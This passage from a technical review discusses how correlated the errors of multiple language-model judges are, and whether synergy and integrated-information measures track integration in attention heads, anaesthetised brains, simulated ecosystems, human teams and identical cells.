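The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Applied to Chen's correlations, the same formula gives 1.25 votes for an unlimited number of copies and 2.4 for an unlimited number of different models. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human panels on the same kinds of task. That comparison is biased towards the humans, because the answer key was the majority opinion of the same pool of people.

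Correlations between pairs of agents do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and every pair's errors are independent. All three could be wrong together an eighth of the time, a quarter of the time or never. Chen found that all 67 models failed together on 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Analysing only pairs can therefore underestimate overlap, just as it can miss synergy.

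### Overlap as evidence of shared weights

Chen's comparison suggests that shared weights increase overlap. But models with different weights overlap only slightly more when they come from the same family. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. In Chen's 15-model pool, the corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.46 on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

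The overlap also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, nearly as high as the 0.80 that Chen found between answers from one model. Overlap is therefore a poor sign of shared identity, since by that measure these three models would be close to one individual when forecasting. Some of this correlation probably comes from the events. If two forecasters always give a probability of 50 per cent, the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes are perfectly correlated, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

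An investigator who suspects that two agents run the same model would have to compare the overlap in their answers with the overlap among other models on the same questions. Even then, a single pair could mislead. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two, although the models could share an undisclosed origin.

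Using different weights also does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on whether they accepted false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal states. If the two error rates are p1 and p2 and the error correlation is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

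**p1p2 + ρ√[p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)]**

With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. This can happen because, in the formula, shared errors also depend on each model's error rate. If both models have an error rate of 20 per cent, the same drop in correlation reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the model from the other family has an error rate of 25 per cent, they fall only to 9.5 per cent.

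Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these errors without an answer key by asking two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

Overlap may become even weaker evidence of shared weights as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made errors that were more alike, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company.

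## Whether synergy tracks integration in other systems

Nobody has an independent way to tell how integrated a group of language-model agents is, so experiments on such groups cannot show whether synergy measures track integration. Researchers have applied these measures, or closely related ones, to five other kinds of system where they could compare the results with something else.

| System | Parts | Target | Measure | Independent check |
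|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Attention heads | The pair's next outputs | Synergy and redundancy that persist over time | Damaging or training chosen heads |
| Brain | Brain regions | The pair's next activity | Revised Φ | Losing and regaining responsiveness |
| Simulated ecosystem | Species | The group's next population sizes | Information per species | Changing how species interact |
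| Human teams | People | Who is active next | Φ | Scores on shared tasks |
| Clonal cells | One cell and the average of its siblings | The cell's next speed | Redundancy minus synergy | Resemblance to the parent cell |

The measure usually agreed with the checks, but none of them measures integration directly. The first three are more informative than the last two because they include experiments that change the system.

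### Damaging and training attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which draw information from earlier parts of the text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models while the models responded to 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. For each of 100 text fragments, they reduced each head's output to a single number, its overall size. They then estimated, for every pair of heads, how much information was synergistic at both one fragment and the next, and how much was redundant at both.

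They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training snapshots, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. The ranks only compare heads within the same model, so a "synergistic" head may still have more redundancy than synergy.

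Three experiments tested whether the synergistic heads matter:

- *Switching heads off.* The researchers gave the damaged model text that the intact model had written, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next fragment. The probabilities diverged more when they switched off the most synergistic heads first than when they used a random order.
- *Adding noise.* They disrupted a quarter of the heads and tested the model on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.
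- *Training half the heads.* With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half of a small Qwen model gave better results than training a random half (by 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by 5.0). With supervised training, which half they trained made no significant difference.

Each kind of training had only five runs. The standard deviations describe the variation between runs, so a difference of 5.0 standard deviations is very consistent but not necessarily a large gain in accuracy.

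These experiments show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that they combine information. Removing a head with unique information would also harm performance. A more direct test would switch off two heads separately and then together, to see whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. In the comparison with random heads, the damage may depend on layer rather than synergy, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers while the random heads are spread throughout the model. Other researchers have removed middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the tasks in those studies may have required little integration.

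Memory could also affect the ranking. If two unconnected parts each keep a private random bit, this kind of persistent synergy is 2 bits under MMI, and negative values elsewhere in the decomposition cancel the excess. The paper gives Williams and Beer's redundancy function, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI, but both functions give 2 bits here. Heads whose output size changes slowly and independently could therefore rank as synergistic. Training could produce such heads, so the comparison with an untrained model does not rule this out.

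Even if the result is correct, it concerns the parts of one model. Attention heads, unlike copies of a model, have different weights, and training adjusts them together to produce a single output. Synergy among the heads inside each copy is not evidence for or against synergy between the copies.

### Brains under anaesthesia

The study of attention heads borrowed its method from brain research. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) analysed brain scans of 100 people in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, building on the group's earlier map of synergy in the brain. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* summarises that map as showing higher redundancy in regions for sensation and movement, and higher synergy in association regions, which support complex thought.

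This division depends partly on the target. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* recorded electrical activity in five marmosets as they heard sequences with unexpected sounds. The signals carried synergistic information about the surprises even within the auditory cortex, a sensory region. In a simulation of the brain circuit, where the researchers could control the connections, synergy between auditory and frontal regions required strong long-distance connections in both directions.

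Luppi and colleagues used the revised Φ to study loss of consciousness. This measure adds the lasting redundancy back and counts transfers of information as well as synergy. They scanned 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after brain injury. In both the anaesthetised volunteers and the patients, the revised Φ between several association regions was lower than in awake volunteers, and it recovered when the volunteers woke. It was higher in some other areas, including parts of the frontal cortex, but these increases varied with the method of analysis.

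*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to macaques, marmosets and mice. Anaesthesia lowered the average revised Φ in all four species, with every drug or combination except one of the two used in mice.

They also analysed an experiment in which electrical stimulation woke macaques that were still receiving propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus, deep in the brain, restored both responsiveness and the revised Φ. Strong stimulation of a nearby control site restored neither. This is good evidence that the measure follows the animal's state and not just the presence of the drug. But weak stimulation of the control site slightly raised the revised Φ without waking the animal. The experiment also stimulated only two macaques, one of them at the control site.

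The revised Φ also predicted the macaques' alertness better than the other measures in the study. Together, four measures explained 57 per cent of the variation in alertness, and the revised Φ accounted for about half of that. When the researchers added ordinary correlation between regions, the revised Φ still contributed about three times as much as correlation did.

The result depended considerably on the choice of measure. The original Φ did not change significantly in anaesthetised humans or macaques, and it rose in mice and marmosets. There are good theoretical reasons to prefer the revised Φ, but it can be positive even when the parts do not affect each other. Suppose two regions each keep 90 per cent of their last value and add new random input, all values are normally distributed, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The original Φ is then zero, but the revised Φ is 0.16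 bits. Brain regions receive much common input, and stimulating the thalamus could supply more. The study's correction for estimation bias does not address this, because shuffling the data removes the link between past and future altogether.

The location of the changes is also hard to interpret. Synergy fell most in visual, touch and movement regions, although association regions were affected too. If synergy marks where the brain integrates information, one might expect the greatest losses in association regions, where synergy is highest. Luppi and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects the distribution of a type of inhibitory cell that many anaesthetics act on.

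### Changing how species interact

In a simulation, researchers know exactly which parts affect each other and can change the rules. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues simulated evolution with up to 1,024 species in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025). Each species' chance of reproducing depended on which others were present, and mutations created new species. They ran 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate.

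They define an individual as a group of species that predicts its own future better than any of its parts do, and that would predict it worse if another species joined. Their measure is Krakauer and colleagues' organismal individuality, A*, divided by the number of species. The division is needed because A* itself never falls when a group grows.

At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. Single species scored highest at mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045. No stable populations formed above about 0.05.

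The score is less affected by memory than some of the other measures. Six unconnected species with equally good memories score the same as one of them alone. A group's score exceeds its members' average only if the group carries more information about its joint future than the sum of what each member carries about its own. Synergy can produce this excess, but so can one species responding to another, so the score does not measure synergy directly.

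Rajpal and colleagues then made every species affect every other equally strongly. The species were still coupled, but no groups larger than two emerged. This supports Riedl and Rosas's claim that integration requires differentiated parts. In the original simulation, the high-scoring groups had unequal interactions, including some between predators and prey.

A second measure, the revised Φ between a single species and the rest of the ecosystem, peaked close to the mutation rate at which the larger groups broke up. Whether integration appeared to peak or disappear near that rate therefore depended on whether the analysis divided the ecosystem into one species and its surroundings or looked at groups.

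### Turn-taking and team performance

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied a version of the original Φ to 68 teams of four people. The teams worked either face to face or by text chat on tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and copying text into a shared document. Engel and Malone recorded only who was speaking or writing at each step, and computed Φ between the two subgroups of each team that were most independent of each other.

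Teams with higher Φ tended to perform better across the tasks (r = 0.37, p = 0.003), a correlation that corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in performance. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation fell to 0.29. In a second study, which covered 999 Wikipedia articles, groups of editors with higher Φ tended to produce better articles, even after accounting for the number of editors and how often they edited.

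It is unclear whether Φ predicts performance because it detects integration. Engel and Malone acknowledge that simpler measures might work as well, such as how evenly people participate and how much effort they put in. The calculation does not use the content of the messages, so a team whose members repeat each other can score the same as one whose members build on each other's ideas.

Φ can also be zero even when coordination is obvious. If four people in a chat always write in the same order, each message determines who writes next, which gives 2 bits of information. But any subgroup of two carries 1 bit about its own next state, so Φ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. An analyst who recorded only which agent posted at each step would have the same problem with logs of language-model agents.

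*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* studied artificial networks that learn to predict their environment, and found that emergence and accuracy were correlated as the networks evolved. Like the correlation in human teams, this does not show whether synergy improves performance or merely accompanies it.

### Genetically identical cells

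Cells with the same genes are perhaps the closest biological parallel to copies with the same weights. For *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) filmed *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism. They followed seven communities, each growing from one cell to eight, and tracked 105 cells in total.

Their measure is the same as Krakauer and colleagues' A* − A (redundancy minus synergy), with a cell's speed as the system and its siblings' average speed as the environment.

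Redundancy significantly exceeded synergy in 97 per cent of cells soon after division, 38 per cent in the middle of their lives and 75 per cent shortly before the next division. In another 27 per cent of middle-phase cells, speed was related to the siblings' average, but redundancy and synergy did not differ significantly. Synergy significantly exceeded redundancy in only one of 98 middle-phase cells, fewer than the roughly five that the test would produce by chance.

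These results fit the expectation that identical units mostly share redundant information. However, the cells slow down just before and after dividing, and siblings divide at about the same time. This shared timing could create redundancy even if the cells did not affect each other. Ikegami and colleagues exclude the early and late phases when they compare daughters with their parents, because the changes in speed would distort the comparison. The same changes could also affect the percentages above.

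A balance near zero also does not mean that synergy is absent. Ikegami and colleagues argue that these cells must have some synergy, because MMI gives them equal, positive amounts of synergy and redundancy, but BROJA could give zero for both, as it does for the divided pair. Using the siblings' average is another limitation, because it could hide a cell's response to a particular combination of siblings.

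The independent check does little to show whether synergy tracks integration. Daughters with a balance near zero resembled their parents less than daughters with excess redundancy did (p = 0.041), but the overall comparison of all three cell types narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In any case, a daughter's difference from its parent is evidence of individual variation rather than integration with its siblings.

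### Larger groups and unconnected parts

The studies of attention heads and brains mostly analysed pairs, which can miss synergy among larger sets. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* used O-information to find synergistic groups of brain regions that pairwise correlation does not reveal. Luppi and colleagues' 2026 study partly addressed the limits of pairwise analysis by sampling 2,000 sets of six regions and computing the revised Φ between two halves of each set. The effects of anaesthesia were stronger than in the analysis of pairs, and the fall in revised Φ was now significant for both treatments in mice. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to pairs, although the method still treats each set as two parts.

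A further control would apply the measures to parts that cannot affect each other. None of the studies appears to have done this. Researchers could pair a region in one person's brain with a region in another's, or an attention head in one copy of a model with a head in a second copy answering an unrelated prompt. Any synergy in these pairs would have to come from memory, chance or the method itself. If heads from separate copies showed the same ranking as heads within one copy, the middle-layer pattern would not be evidence of integration.
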